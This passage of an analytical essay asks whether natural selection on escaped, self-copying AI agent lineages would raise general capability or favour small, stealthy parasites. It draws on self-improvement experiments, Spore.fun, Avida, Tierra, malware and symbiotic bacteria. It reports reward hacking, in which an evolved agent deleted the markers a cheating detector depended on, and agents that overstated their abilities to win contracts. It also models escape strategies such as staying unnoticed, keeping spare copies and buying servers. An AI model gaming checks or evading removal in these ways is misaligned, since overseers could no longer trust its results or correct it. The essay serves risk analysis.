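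With an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and only 200 task attempts per run, the Mendel system raised the score from 50.8% to 93% on 60 Polyglot tasks and from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. HGM started from the same scores and reached 77.9% on Polyglot and 73.3% on SWE-bench. The agent that Mendel evolved on Polyglot also improved from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, while the score of HGM's agent fell to 13.3%.

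*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest transfer so far. Its system, AIDE², evolves agents that do machine-learning research. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. On four benchmarks not used in selection, the final agent matched or beat an agent that engineers had developed over two years. Some of the largest gains came on a benchmark involving a physics-based weather model, a subject absent from the selection tasks. All four benchmarks still required the agent to improve code against a numerical target, but that covers a wide range of work.

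In all these experiments, the base model's weights stay fixed and only the scaffold (the prompts, tools and code around the model) evolves. A better scaffold helps a lineage, but the model limits what any scaffold can achieve. Liu and colleagues note that their extra evidence helps only if the model can use it to work out why an attempt failed. To improve past that limit, a lineage would need a better base model.

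### Raising the score without doing the task

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out the results of tools it had never run. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted the tool use as invented. The maximum score was 2 points.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing how often the model invented results. Another scored the full 2 points after only two edits in its lineage, because it had deleted the code that added the markers, against explicit instructions. The model could still invent results, but without the markers the scoring program could not detect them. Zhang and colleagues saw more of this behaviour when agents could read the scoring code.

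*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports a similar case from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. One user said the system had invented a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length". *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models improve agents, also had to guard against models looking up the benchmark's answers online, and gave zero to any attempt in which this was confirmed.

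A benchmark score can also rise without cheating but with little improvement on other tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) ran the DGM and HGM on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro with a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Scores on those tasks rose from 60% to 86.7% with the DGM and 88.3% with the HGM. On two other coding benchmarks, the DGM's agents scored about one point below the starting agent and the HGM's about one point above it. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that evolving agents to write working code made the code only marginally more secure.

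During the AIDE² run, the rate at which agents gamed their scores fell from 55% to 32% on a type of programming task outside the selection benchmark, below the 39% of the human-built agent. This is only an apparent exception, because AIDE² accepted rewrites according to results on hidden data, and an agent that merely inflated the score it could see gained nothing.

In each case, changes spread if they raised the score used for selection, and other qualities improved only if the same changes also improved them. If that score is survival, deleting the markers that a detector relies on is an adaptation rather than cheating. In the DGM, deleting them took two edits.

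### Replacing the benchmark with survival

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classes the DGM as breeding, because people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the DGM as a step towards an open ecosystem. Even if it is, five features that help produce its gains would change outside the laboratory.

| Feature | In the experiments | In the wild |
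|---|---|---|
| Score | Dozens of results per agent, with a log of each failure | Removed or still running, often for unrelated reasons |
| Failure | The system discards a broken child and keeps the parent | A broken agent may have been the only copy |
| Compute | The researchers pay | Each copy has to find or earn it |
| Archive | Weak variants remain available as parents | Weak variants disappear |
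| Size and visibility | No effect on the score | May raise the removal rate |

A benchmark produces dozens of results for a new agent within hours, and the logs show what went wrong. In the wild, a copy's only result each week is whether it is still running, and a deleted copy leaves no log for its relatives to read. Evolution is slower with so little information. Suppose a new variant leaves 5% more descendants per generation than the others, in a population of constant size. By a standard result in population genetics, it will die out by chance about nine times in ten while it is still rare. The same improvement might have to arise ten times before it spread, whereas the DGM would store it the first time. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove in a simple model that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted variant starts out rare enough,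 and that inherited learning removes this dependence on how rare the variant is at the start.

Agents can improve without a score. Ren and colleagues built a system called ELITE in which a model reads an agent's code, proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately. It then combines the compatible ones into a single descendant. Nobody tests the agents on tasks during the run, and automatic checks confirm only that the program runs and can use its tools.

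ELITE raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60% to 85.6%, almost as much as the DGM did. It also gained nine and five points on the two other benchmarks, where the DGM had gained nothing. So selection by score had missed general improvements that were available from that starting point. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the Pro score ended at 59.4% and the other two scores fell far below their starting levels.

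Survival provides this kind of check automatically, because a copy that cannot run has no descendants. But it does not provide ELITE's instructions to the model to look for weaknesses in the agent and name a capability to improve. A lineage that keeps trying to become more capable therefore still grows without the benchmark, but more slowly, while growth in a lineage that doesn't try depends entirely on whether capability helps copies survive.

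Edits that break the program stop growth only in lineages whose copies edit themselves without a backup. The quiet variant from the earlier example has a weekly fitness of 1.15. Suppose that half of its edits break the program, roughly the DGM's rate. If copies edit only their offspring, fitness falls to about 1.04 and the lineage still grows. If every copy rewrites itself in place once a week, fitness falls below 0.6, and a thousand copies would be gone in about three months. A lineage that never edits keeps its fitness of 1.15, so selection favours editing only if the successful edits soon make up the difference.

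A single failure can also end a lineage, whereas an agent that solves nine benchmark tasks and fails the tenth still scores 90%. In Lo and Zhao's model, all copies face the same conditions in each generation, and those that take the wrong action leave no offspring. If one action is right 90% of the time, a lineage in which every copy takes it has the highest average growth but a 90% chance of extinction within 22 generations. The best long-run strategy is for 90% of the copies to take that action and 10% to take the other. The equivalent for a lineage that edits itself is to try a new version on only some copies, which is safer but slower.

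Obtaining compute is less of an obstacle than the DGM's original cost suggests. In tests by Ren and colleagues, a DGM run on the cheap DeepSeek model cost about $45, though it made far fewer task attempts than in 2025. An ELITE run cost about $8. AIDE² gave every agent the same fixed budget for each task, so its gains could not have come from spending more.

An AIDE² agent had a fixed budget and gained nothing by finishing under it, while a copy in the wild might run longer on what it saved. Making several attempts at every task, as the DGM does, would use a lot of such a copy's resources. Capability stops growing, or shrinks, if extra ability uses more resources than it brings in, as happened in the token condition of the arithmetic market.

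The evidence on the archive is mixed. Without an archive, the DGM improved by only three points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. But ELITE keeps a single lineage, and AIDE² always edits the best agent so far, though it can consult earlier attempts. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which lacks the DGM's wide choice of parents, rose from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks, according to a survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Stepping stones may matter less as models get better at choosing edits, because fewer improvements then have to pass through a worse version. An agent can also store its own earlier versions, since code takes up little space. Losing the archive would probably stop growth in lineages with poor models and slow it in lineages with good ones.

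A penalty for size or visibility can reverse capability growth instead of slowing it. If owners delete the copies that use the most compute, the resulting selection for lower compute use may also reduce capability, even where capability helps copies survive.

Whether gains build on one another also depends partly on whether the test measures the skills needed for self-editing. In the DGM, both require programming, so a higher score usually means a better editor. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the original DGM on predicting which research papers a conference would accept. Its median score on new papers was zero. A version that could also rewrite its own improvement procedure reached 0.71, although some of that gain came from learning to give answers in the required format.

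In the wild, whether selection also improves a lineage's ability to edit itself depends on which skills keep copies running. If copies survive by writing software for unfamiliar machines, each gain in that skill helps them make the next edit. If they survive by staying unnoticed on one kind of neglected account, selection doesn't preserve their skill at editing themselves. Capability growth through selection would then stop, even with a clear signal, free compute and a full archive.

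### A test without a top score

Supporters of the capability prediction can reply that survival is a harder test than any benchmark. Agents can run out of benchmark tasks to solve. The DGM's rule for choosing parents excludes any agent with a perfect score, and the best Mendel agent had only four of its 60 Polyglot tasks left to solve. Survival has no top score, because defenders change their methods and other lineages compete for the same machines, so a variant that does well this year may do badly next year without having changed.

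Survival is also harder to fake than a benchmark score. An agent can fool a scoring program by deleting the markers that the program looks for, but it cannot gain descendants by editing a record of how many it has. Lo and Zhao prove that if agents evaluate themselves against the wrong target, searching more widely only takes them to the wrong behaviour faster. Natural selection acts on real outcomes and can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

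This is a good argument that selection would continue long after a benchmark had stopped distinguishing between agents, but a weaker one that general capability would rise, because a test can have no upper limit and still measure only a narrow skill. Boudry points out that people have selected chess computers for strength for decades without making them harder to control. Those programs also never ran out of stronger opponents, and they still only play chess.

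Breadth seems to depend more on the variety of the test than on its difficulty. Srikanth and colleagues deliberately selected on three families of tasks, so that general methods would do better than tricks suited to one. No one would choose the problems for a lineage in the wild. Its members would face whatever kinds of problem their hosts, defenders and rivals presented, which might be very few if the lineage found a quiet enough place to live.

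## The case that survival selection raises general capability

People who expect capability to rise doubt that a lineage could live in such a quiet place for long. Their case has four premises.

1. To last in the wild, a lineage has to keep obtaining compute, money or access to machines.
2. Its hosts, its rivals and the people trying to remove it keep changing.
3. General ability copes with change better than fixed tricks do.
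4. The survival and copying that general ability adds are worth more than the compute it uses.

If all four are true and copies inherit their ability, more capable copies will leave more descendants and the median copy will improve. bturtel reaches roughly this conclusion about both capability and stealth. Much of the reasoning goes back to Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which argued for something else.

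### What Hendrycks argued

Hendrycks expects accurate, efficient and adaptable agents to spread faster than others. He adds that some would gain an edge by deceiving, copying themselves to other computers and acquiring resources. He also argues that variety matters most where conditions keep changing, as they do in most real settings.

His conclusion is about selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He also thinks AIs will overtake people at almost everything, because computers are fast, AIs can learn from far more material than a person can, and companies and armies compete to adopt the best systems. Those reasons would hold even if no AI ever escaped. One of his examples is the move from Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess computer, which could only play chess, to AlphaZero, which learned several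 board games from their rules. Selection favoured generality in that case, but researchers did the selecting.

Several traits on his list need little general ability. An agent spreads if it merely appears useful, or if a firm relies on it so heavily in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. In an appendix, he argues that agents with many competitors face trade-offs, so pursuing an aim such as individual power to the extreme can lower their fitness. The same reasoning applies to capability, which can also lower fitness if pursued to the extreme.

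Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that people who choose between AIs may prefer docile ones. This objection is weaker in the wild, where nobody is choosing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's concern doesn't depend on selection raising general capability. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they think evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matches people at every task, because an efficient self-copier would eventually divert energy and computing power that people need.

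An economist complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments, although the field has many formal models. A small model helps with the four premises. In this model, the learning and quiet variants discussed earlier have weekly fitnesses of 1.10 and 1.15, respectively. Occasionally, a provider closes the gap through which the quiet copies get their compute, which removes 99% of them but only 20% of the learning copies.

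Between closures, the quiet variant gains about 4.5% a week on the learning one, so it needs 99 weeks to make up for its heavier loss at each closure. If a gap closes every year, the learning copies are ahead by about 8 to 1 after the first closure and 60 to 1 after the second. If a gap closes every four years, the quiet copies are ahead by about 130 to 1 after the first. The premises can therefore all be loosely true and still lead to the wrong conclusion. The result depends on how often conditions change, how heavy the losses are at each change, and how far the learning copies fall behind in between.

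The model also assumes that copies survive a closure by learning, but having copies on several kinds of host might work just as well.

### Earning a living on Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the closest thing so far to a test of whether selection by income rewards ability. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing, launched it in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied it over the following months. Each agent issued its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly because others are talking about it. The agent promoted the coin on the social network X and paid for its compute from the proceeds.

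If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. Its offspring inherited its settings with random changes, for example to how often they posted. An agent that did not reach the target within a fixed period, such as 14 days, had to delete itself. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were gone, while the original's coin was worth $1.1 million and its wallet held about $114,000.

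Attention seems to have mattered far more than skill. The first two offspring, Adam and Eve, attracted large sums from speculators almost as soon as their coins went on sale, before either had much chance to show any skill. Hu and Rong judge that hype influenced fitness more than any trait in the agents' code did. Selection also had little variation in ability to act on, because every agent used the same language model. Adam and Eve even started with identical code. They diverged as their memories filled with different conversations, until Adam rejected human-designed features for its offspring and Eve welcomed them. In terms of the Price equation, there is no sign of a covariance between general capability and fitness.

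Conditions did change quickly. Traders known as snipers watched the wallets that funded new coins and bought up the supply as soon as it appeared, which ruined the earliest launches. The developers responded by spreading the money over seven launches and picking the one the snipers had affected least. When ordinary buyers complained, the developers wrote a third version that started launches at random and abandoned any that looked suspicious. The ability to solve an unfamiliar problem was clearly valuable here, but it came from the developers rather than from evolution in the agents.

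Thirteen offspring are too few to show what longer selection would do, and meme coin markets are designed to reward attention. A supporter of the capability prediction could reasonably argue that agents that sold useful work would face different selection pressure. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns money online until it can afford another server, then installs a copy of itself there. In one of the paper's examples, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. That income came from volume, and one narrow skill would be enough to produce it.

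Selling work may also reward misrepresentation. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents learned to overstate their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

*OpenLife* (2026) supports the premise better. As its agents' budgets shrank and their logins began to fail, they stopped trying to maximise output and turned to writing that only they could produce. They also left general platforms for ones that suited them better, and put more effort into relationships than into broadcasting. An essay by one of them became a book, and its sale brought in a first income. Nobody had scripted this sequence of moves, and a fixed routine would probably have kept posting until the money ran out. But these agents adapted as individuals, not through selection.

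Spending money takes less skill than earning it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents EternalSeedBox, a program that reproduces by buying a server with bitcoin from a commercial marketplace and starting a new instance on it. A fixed list of steps could cover the whole purchase. A lineage does need resources, as the first premise states, but it can obtain them with a single method for as long as that method works.

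### Parasites and complexity in Avida

Biologists have used Avida, a successor to the program world Tierra, to measure how opponents affect the evolution of complex abilities. Avida contains small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. They can evolve to perform nine logic functions on binary numbers. NAND is the only logic operation among their basic instructions, so a function's complexity can be measured by the number of NANDs it needs. The simplest functions need one, and the hardest, EQU, needs five. EQU compares two numbers bit by bit, and the shortest program that performs it has nearly 20 instructions that must work together exactly.

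In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Richard Lenski and colleagues (2003) gave programs extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions, with more time for harder ones. EQU, the hardest, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, so the large reward for a complex ability was ineffective without smaller rewards for simpler ones.

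For escaped agents, this means selection cannot build a skill whose early stages do nothing for survival. Supporters can fairly answer that a language model doesn't need to build most of its skills from nothing, and that an agent which edits itself on purpose can make several changes at once. These advantages help a lineage cross a gap between one useful stage and the next, but selection will still not preserve a skill that brings no benefit once complete.

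In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) dropped the larger rewards for harder functions and added parasites. In their version of Avida, a program obtained resources by performing any function, easy or hard. A parasite could infect a program only if the two shared a function, and it then took 80% of the program's processor time.

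EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. Zaman and colleagues argue that an arms race alone does not explain this difference, because a harder function protected a host only from parasites that lacked that function. Hosts could have escaped by cycling among easy functions, with the parasites following them.

The parasites prevented this by becoming generalists. Many came to perform four or five functions each, including ones that few hosts still used, so a host that returned to an old function was soon parasitised again. Hosts were safest switching to a function that no parasite could yet perform, and once parasites could perform the easy ones, only harder functions were left.

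Zaman and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the parasites. Removing them halfway through left the hosts much simpler at the end. Freezing the parasite population in its halfway state, or replaying parasites recorded in an earlier run, raised host complexity somewhat, but less than parasites that could evolve in response to the hosts. When the researchers replaced the populations with a series of single mutants, each able to beat the last, the hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.

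This is strong evidence that opponents who adapt can drive up complexity even when complexity itself isn't rewarded. A security team that studies what it finds and remembers old methods would push an AI lineage towards complexity more than a fixed defence would.

It is much weaker evidence for general capability. Most hosts performed only one function, because each additional function exposed them to more parasites, and they had switched from an easy function to a hard one. The parasites did come to perform more functions, and an AI lineage on hijacked machines resembles them more than it resembles the hosts. Their breadth counts against the stealth prediction that a lineage will come to depend on fewer kinds of host. But a parasite that performed five functions, and could infect hosts that used those five, was no better prepared for a sixth.

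The results also depend on how complex the founders were. Complexity rose slightly even without parasites, because the founders could do only the simplest thing that kept them alive, and any simpler mutant died. Stephen Jay Gould compared such a trend to a drunkard who leaves a bar and ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks the other direction. Zaman and colleagues also ran populations whose founders could perform only EQU. With parasites, complexity fell quickly at first, then settled at about the level that populations with simple founders had reached. Without parasites, it ended lower still.

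An agent that escaped today would resemble the founders that began with EQU, because it would bring knowledge of organic chemistry, contract law and many other subjects that have nothing to do with surviving on someone else's server. If selection pulls abilities towards the level needed to compete with opponents, capability would rise only if the agent started below that level.

Another result supports the capability side more clearly. Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved alone. Selection had favoured lineages that could change quickly, whatever function they were using. The equivalent in an AI lineage would be skill at rewriting itself for an unfamiliar host, which probably draws on general ability.

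### Digital Red Queen

Language models have now replaced random mutation in a similar contest. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the game Core War, in which short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The aim is to crash the others and be the last one running. At every step, the surviving warriors split a fixed number of points equally, so the score depends on staying alive and outlasting opponents. A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and revised the warriors.

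Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against one human-written opponent at a time, for 294 opponents. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 283 of the opponents. But the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9% of them, because it had adapted to the one it trained against.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the contest in rounds. In each round, the model evolved a new warrior to beat the winners of earlier rounds. They measured the warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors, none of them used in its evolution, that it could beat or tie with. Over 96 runs, average generality rose from round to round. It rose even when a new warrior faced only the previous winner, although cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were then more common. Facing up to ten earlier winners reduced these cycles by 77%.

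The comparison supports the third premise in one respect. Programs selected against changing targets coped better with unfamiliar opponents than programs selected against a single target, which developed brittle tricks. The human-written warriors also serve as a capability test in this setting.

They are all still Core War opponents, however, and how the winners achieved their breadth fits poorly with the premise. The most successful warriors started many threads (parts of a program that run side by side) and accessed little of the memory. An opponent has to stop every thread to kill such a program. One evolved warrior beat or tied with about 85% of the human programs without learning anything about its opponents. Broad success therefore doesn't require general ability, because some fixed tricks work almost everywhere. For an AI lineage, keeping spare copies in many unrelated places might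 be such a trick.

The set-up probably helped the warriors in two ways. The search kept an archive of programs with different styles, and it made less progress without one. The warriors also didn't have to supply the resources to run the model that designed them. Larger models did not improve the results significantly in early trials, so in this game at least, a more capable designer would have used more resources for little benefit.

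### What a larger brain costs

*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that even in Avida, programs that perform more tasks, or harder ones, need longer genomes and so take longer to copy. In animals, greater ability requires more energy, since brain tissue uses a great deal of it, and researchers have measured both this energy use and the benefits of ability.

The evidence that large brains help animals in new surroundings comes mostly from species that people have moved. *Big Brains, Enhanced Cognition, and Response of Birds to Novel Environments* (Sol and colleagues, 2005) compared more than 600 attempts to introduce birds outside their native range. Species with large brains for their body size established themselves more often. The advantage seemed to come from innovation, meaning a readiness to try new foods and new ways of feeding. This is close to what the third premise predicts,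 although other differences between the species might also explain the result.

Trevor Fristoe and Carlos Botero (2019) found a second way of coping with a changing environment in *Alternative Ecological Strategies Lead to Avian Brain Size Bimodality in Variable Habitats*. They examined 2,062 bird species and found that places with harsh, unpredictable winters have both large-brained and small-brained birds. The small-brained birds have large bodies, eat food that is hard to digest but always available, and produce many young. They endure bad winters or recover from them, while large-brained birds use their intelligence to survive. A changing environment can therefore favour either intelligence or a combination of toughness and rapid reproduction.

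In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits of Evolving a Larger Brain* (2013), Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred one set of guppies for large brains and another for small ones. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9%. Large-brained females did better at learning to tell different numbers of symbols apart. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced about 19% fewer offspring.

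Kotrschal and colleagues later put both kinds of fish into artificial streams with pike cichlids, which eat guppies in the wild, and counted the survivors every week for five months. Large-brained females had a 13.5% higher survival rate than small-brained ones. Brain size made no detectable difference among males. The researchers suggest that large-brained males are also more colourful, which makes them easier for predators to notice. If so, a trait inherited along with ability can cancel the benefit of that ability.

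If large-brained females have 0.81 times as many offspring as small-brained females and 1.135 times the chance of surviving to have them, their relative fitness is roughly 0.81 × 1.135 = 0.92. They would need a survival advantage of about 23% to match the fitness of small-brained females. The figures come from different experiments, and a female that lives longer may have more broods, so their true relative fitness could be above or below 1. A 2019 study by the same group found that, in tanks without predators, large-brained fish had lifespans 22% shorter than small-brained fish.

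So the fourth premise holds for some guppies and not others, depending on their sex and how dangerous their water is. A supporter can point out that a guppy has to feed its brain all day, while an agent can think hard for ten minutes when a provider changes its login system and use almost no compute for the rest of the month. If ability uses compute only when a copy draws on it, selection would favour it under milder threats than those that favour bigger brains in guppies.

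The reply depends on agents evolving or learning to be economical. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real AI systems already face a charge or a limit on the text they produce, so pressure towards economical agents is normal. They expect poor performance to be a handicap mainly where somebody checks the work. By the same reasoning, a copy that earns money from customers who never check will gain little from being right.

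### The growth of malware

Malware is the one kind of software that has had to survive for decades among changing hosts and determined defenders. *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), an analysis of malware source code, reports that malware has grown considerably in size and complexity. The paper projected from this trend that malware programs with more than a million lines of code, over three times the size of the Apache web server, would soon appear.

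This seems to match what the capability prediction would have us expect of AI lineages, but the objection is that people designed malware, so it did not evolve in the required sense. *The MalSource Dataset* attributes the growth to operating systems that offered more functions to exploit, and to better programming tools and libraries. Projects on this scale also need more labour and possibly larger teams, and the paper says malware development has become an industry. That account does not require copies to vary by themselves or to leave different numbers of descendants.

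Selection can act on designs no matter who produces them, and malware authors reuse code, so what works in one program passes to later ones. Large teams have kept building elaborate programs, which they would have had little reason to do if defenders had consistently eliminated those programs faster than simple ones. This suggests that the survival disadvantage of size and complexity has often been tolerable, even under attack.

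The growth in malware's size does not show that size helped it survive. According to the same analysis, larger programs will contain more defects and vulnerabilities, which is a disadvantage for survival. A million-line program may also be incapable of anything outside its purpose. Malware writers have aims other than persistence, such as stealing passwords or extorting money, and each aim calls for more code. A criminal group keeps a function that earns money even if it makes the program easier to find.

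## The case that survival selection favours small, simple parasites

The case for small, simple lineages starts with those that no criminal group maintains. Their copies only have to last, so a function that doesn't help them survive is a burden. Every ability takes resources to run and to copy, even if a copy never uses it. Hosts already supply many functions, so a variant that drops its own versions of them loses little. Such variants copy faster and become common. Nothing restores a lost function, so the losses build up until the lineage has little more than it needs to live off its host.

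If this argument is right, the copies will have a small footprint, few skills and dependence on a narrow range of hosts, even where no one hunts for them.

### Viral RNA in a test tube

The classic demonstration used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA. Researchers at the University of Illinois had purified replicase, the enzyme that copies this RNA, so they could copy it in a test tube without living cells. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to the RNA molecules if they only had to multiply as fast as possible.

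They let the first reaction run for 20 minutes, then moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a tube of fresh enzyme and building blocks. They made 74 such transfers and shortened the reactions in stages from 20 minutes to 5, so that the molecules that finished copying first would supply most of the next sample.

After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus, and by the ninth, no full-length RNA was detectable. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83% of its length and was producing new copies 15 times as fast as the original. Its shorter length made copying six times as fast, and the rest of the gain came from the replicase enzyme building new RNA 2.6 times as quickly. The RNA no longer needed the genes for the virus's coat and its part of the replicase, because a molecule in a tube needs no coat and the researchers supplied the replicase.

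The experiment shows every step of the argument, but its conditions suited the argument unusually well. Only copying speed mattered, and it depended heavily on length. Every molecule also had about the same chance of being left behind at a transfer, so no ability could have helped it avoid removal. There was also a limit to what the RNA could lose. Mills and colleagues point out that random fragments of the viral RNA cannot complete a copy, so the short molecules must have kept the parts the enzyme needs.

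### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, by the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991), describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs carry their own copying routines and parasites evolved to exploit those routines. Ray started with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself, in a memory that could hold about 60,000 instructions. The system gave each program turns on the processor, introduced random errors, and deleted old or faulty programs once the memory was 80% full. Programs could not overwrite one another, but they could run one another's code.

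A single error could make a program treat the label on its copying routine as the label marking its own end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. This offspring was a parasite: it could not reproduce alone, but it ran the copying routine of a complete program if one was nearby. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions the system executed.

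The parasites had less code to copy, so they outcompeted their hosts until hosts became scarce. Most parasites then died because they had no copying routine within reach, and the hosts recovered. Some 79-instruction hosts were resistant, and the 45-instruction parasite soon disappeared among them, but a 51-instruction descendant got past their resistance. Ray also found hyper-parasites, full-length programs that took control of a parasite when it ran their copying routine and made it copy them instead of itself. They drove the parasites to extinction. One of them was as long as the ancestor, at 80 instructions, with 19 changed, so the smallest program did not always win.

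Whether programs shrank at all depended on how Ray allocated processor time.

| Processor time per turn | Result |
|---|---|
| The same for every program | Many parasites, and self-sufficient programs as short as 22 instructions |
| Proportional to length | Lengths near 80 for a long period, then an abrupt move to 400–800 |
| More than proportional to length | Growth to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000 |

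The 22-instruction program needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, compared with the ancestor's 839. Small size spread where being larger was a disadvantage, as in the token-charging market. An owner who overlooks a fixed amount of unexplained activity on each machine in effect gives every copy the same processor time, which favours small agents. A lineage that earns more by doing more work is closer to the second or third row.

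Short programs were not always simpler. In one long run, a 36-instruction program evolved a version of loop unrolling, a method human programmers use to save time. It copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, whereas the ancestor copied one. Ray considered its algorithm much more complex than the ancestor's, although the program was less than half as long.

### Bacteria that live inside insects

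The genomes of bacteria that live permanently inside other organisms' cells have also shrunk. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, has a genome of about 4.5 million base pairs, the units of DNA. Its relative *Buchnera*, which lives inside insects, has as few as 450,000. *Bacterial genome reductions* attributes the difference to functions and nutrients that the host supplies.

Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, found much smaller genomes. They examined 149 species of planthopper, a group of sap-feeding insects, and two kinds of bacteria that planthoppers have passed from mother to offspring for about 263 million years. The smallest bacterial genome known, from a bacterium called *Vidania*, has 50,141 base pairs and 68 protein-coding genes with known functions. The genome of a *Vidania* lineage in a distantly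 related planthopper shrank independently to 52,460 base pairs and kept nearly the same genes. Both lineages descend from an ancestor whose genome was about three times as large. The researchers found that the two kinds of bacteria had lost many genes, and they found no gains.

Some of the missing genes seem essential to any cell. McCutcheon, Garber and colleagues (2024) report in *How do bacterial endosymbionts work with so few genes?* that bacteria living inside host cells almost always lose the ability to build their own outer envelope once their genomes fall below about 400,000 base pairs. Below about 200,000, they also start to lose genes for making proteins. The host probably provides the membranes, but biologists do not know how most of the other missing functions are replaced.

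These bacteria are not parasites, because they make nutrients that their hosts need. The two smallest *Vidania* genomes retain the genes for making the amino acid phenylalanine. But the genomes of harmful bacteria can shrink too. Nakayama, Harada and colleagues (2025), in *Marked Genome Reduction Driven by a Parasitic Lifestyle*, describe two bacteria with reduced genomes that probably live as parasites inside a single-celled marine organism.

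These genomes could have shrunk even if unused genes did the bacteria no harm. Bacterial mutations tend to delete more DNA than they add, so a stretch that does nothing useful will probably disappear even without selection against it. *Winding paths to simplicity* describes this as part of an explanation by Kuo, Moran and Ochman. Chance has more influence in these bacteria because only a few of them pass to each young insect. Living inside host cells also gives them little opportunity to acquire genes from other bacteria. Selection for economy may contribute too, according to *Attenuated Virulence and Genomic Reductive Evolution in the Entomopathogenic Bacterial Symbiont Species*.

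AI lineages may lack this bias towards deletion. When Pilgrim and colleagues had a model rewrite prompts without any selection, the prompts apparently became more elaborate. An agent that edits its own files may also accumulate unused material, which would then disappear only if carrying it noticeably reduced a copy's chances of survival.

### What a language model can drop

A bacterium can lose the gene for digesting one sugar and keep its other genes. In a language model, however, training spreads each ability across many weights, and each weight contributes to many abilities. An ordinary model uses nearly all its weights to produce every word, whatever the subject, so forgetting organic chemistry would save no compute. The premise that each unused ability takes up resources of its own therefore fails for abilities stored in the weights.

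A lineage can reduce the computing resources its weights require by moving to a smaller model, but that usually weakens many abilities at once, including some it needs. Compressing the existing model carries a similar risk. Selection would then act on whole models, most of them made by others, instead of removing abilities one at a time. General capability could still fall a long way, as a correlated response to selection for models that need fewer resources. But if the smaller model can no longer replicate, that branch of the lineage ends.

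Faster copying would probably matter much less than it did for the RNA. A model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 60 gigabytes and takes 80 minutes to transfer at 100 megabits per second. A model with 2 billion weights takes a little over five minutes. If a copy reproduces once a week, the time saved is less than 1% of a generation. Running costs are a stronger reason to shrink, because a large model needs expensive hardware for as long as it runs and a small one fits on many more machines.

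The premise works better for prompts, notes and code, which can lose one passage at a time. If an agent's model reads 4,000 tokens of old, unused notes 500 times a day, deleting them saves up to two million tokens of reading a day. Selection could trim a prompt this way until it covered only one method of survival, while the model underneath stayed as capable as before. A new prompt could undo the narrowing, as with the silent agents in the arithmetic market.

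The premise that lost abilities are not restored is also weaker for AI. A bacterium sealed inside an insect cell can seldom pick up new genes, whereas an agent with an internet connection can download a larger model or copy a missing tool from a public site. Losses become hard to reverse if the agent also loses the routine that looks for replacements. That routine uses resources every week and may bring no benefit for years, so selection for lower resource use could well remove it.

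### Chatbot personas that spread through users

The nearest case observed so far involves text and chatbots, not escaped agents. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes a wave of chatbot personas that claimed to be conscious and encouraged their users to publicise them. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because they often wrote about spirals, as well as recursion and awakening.

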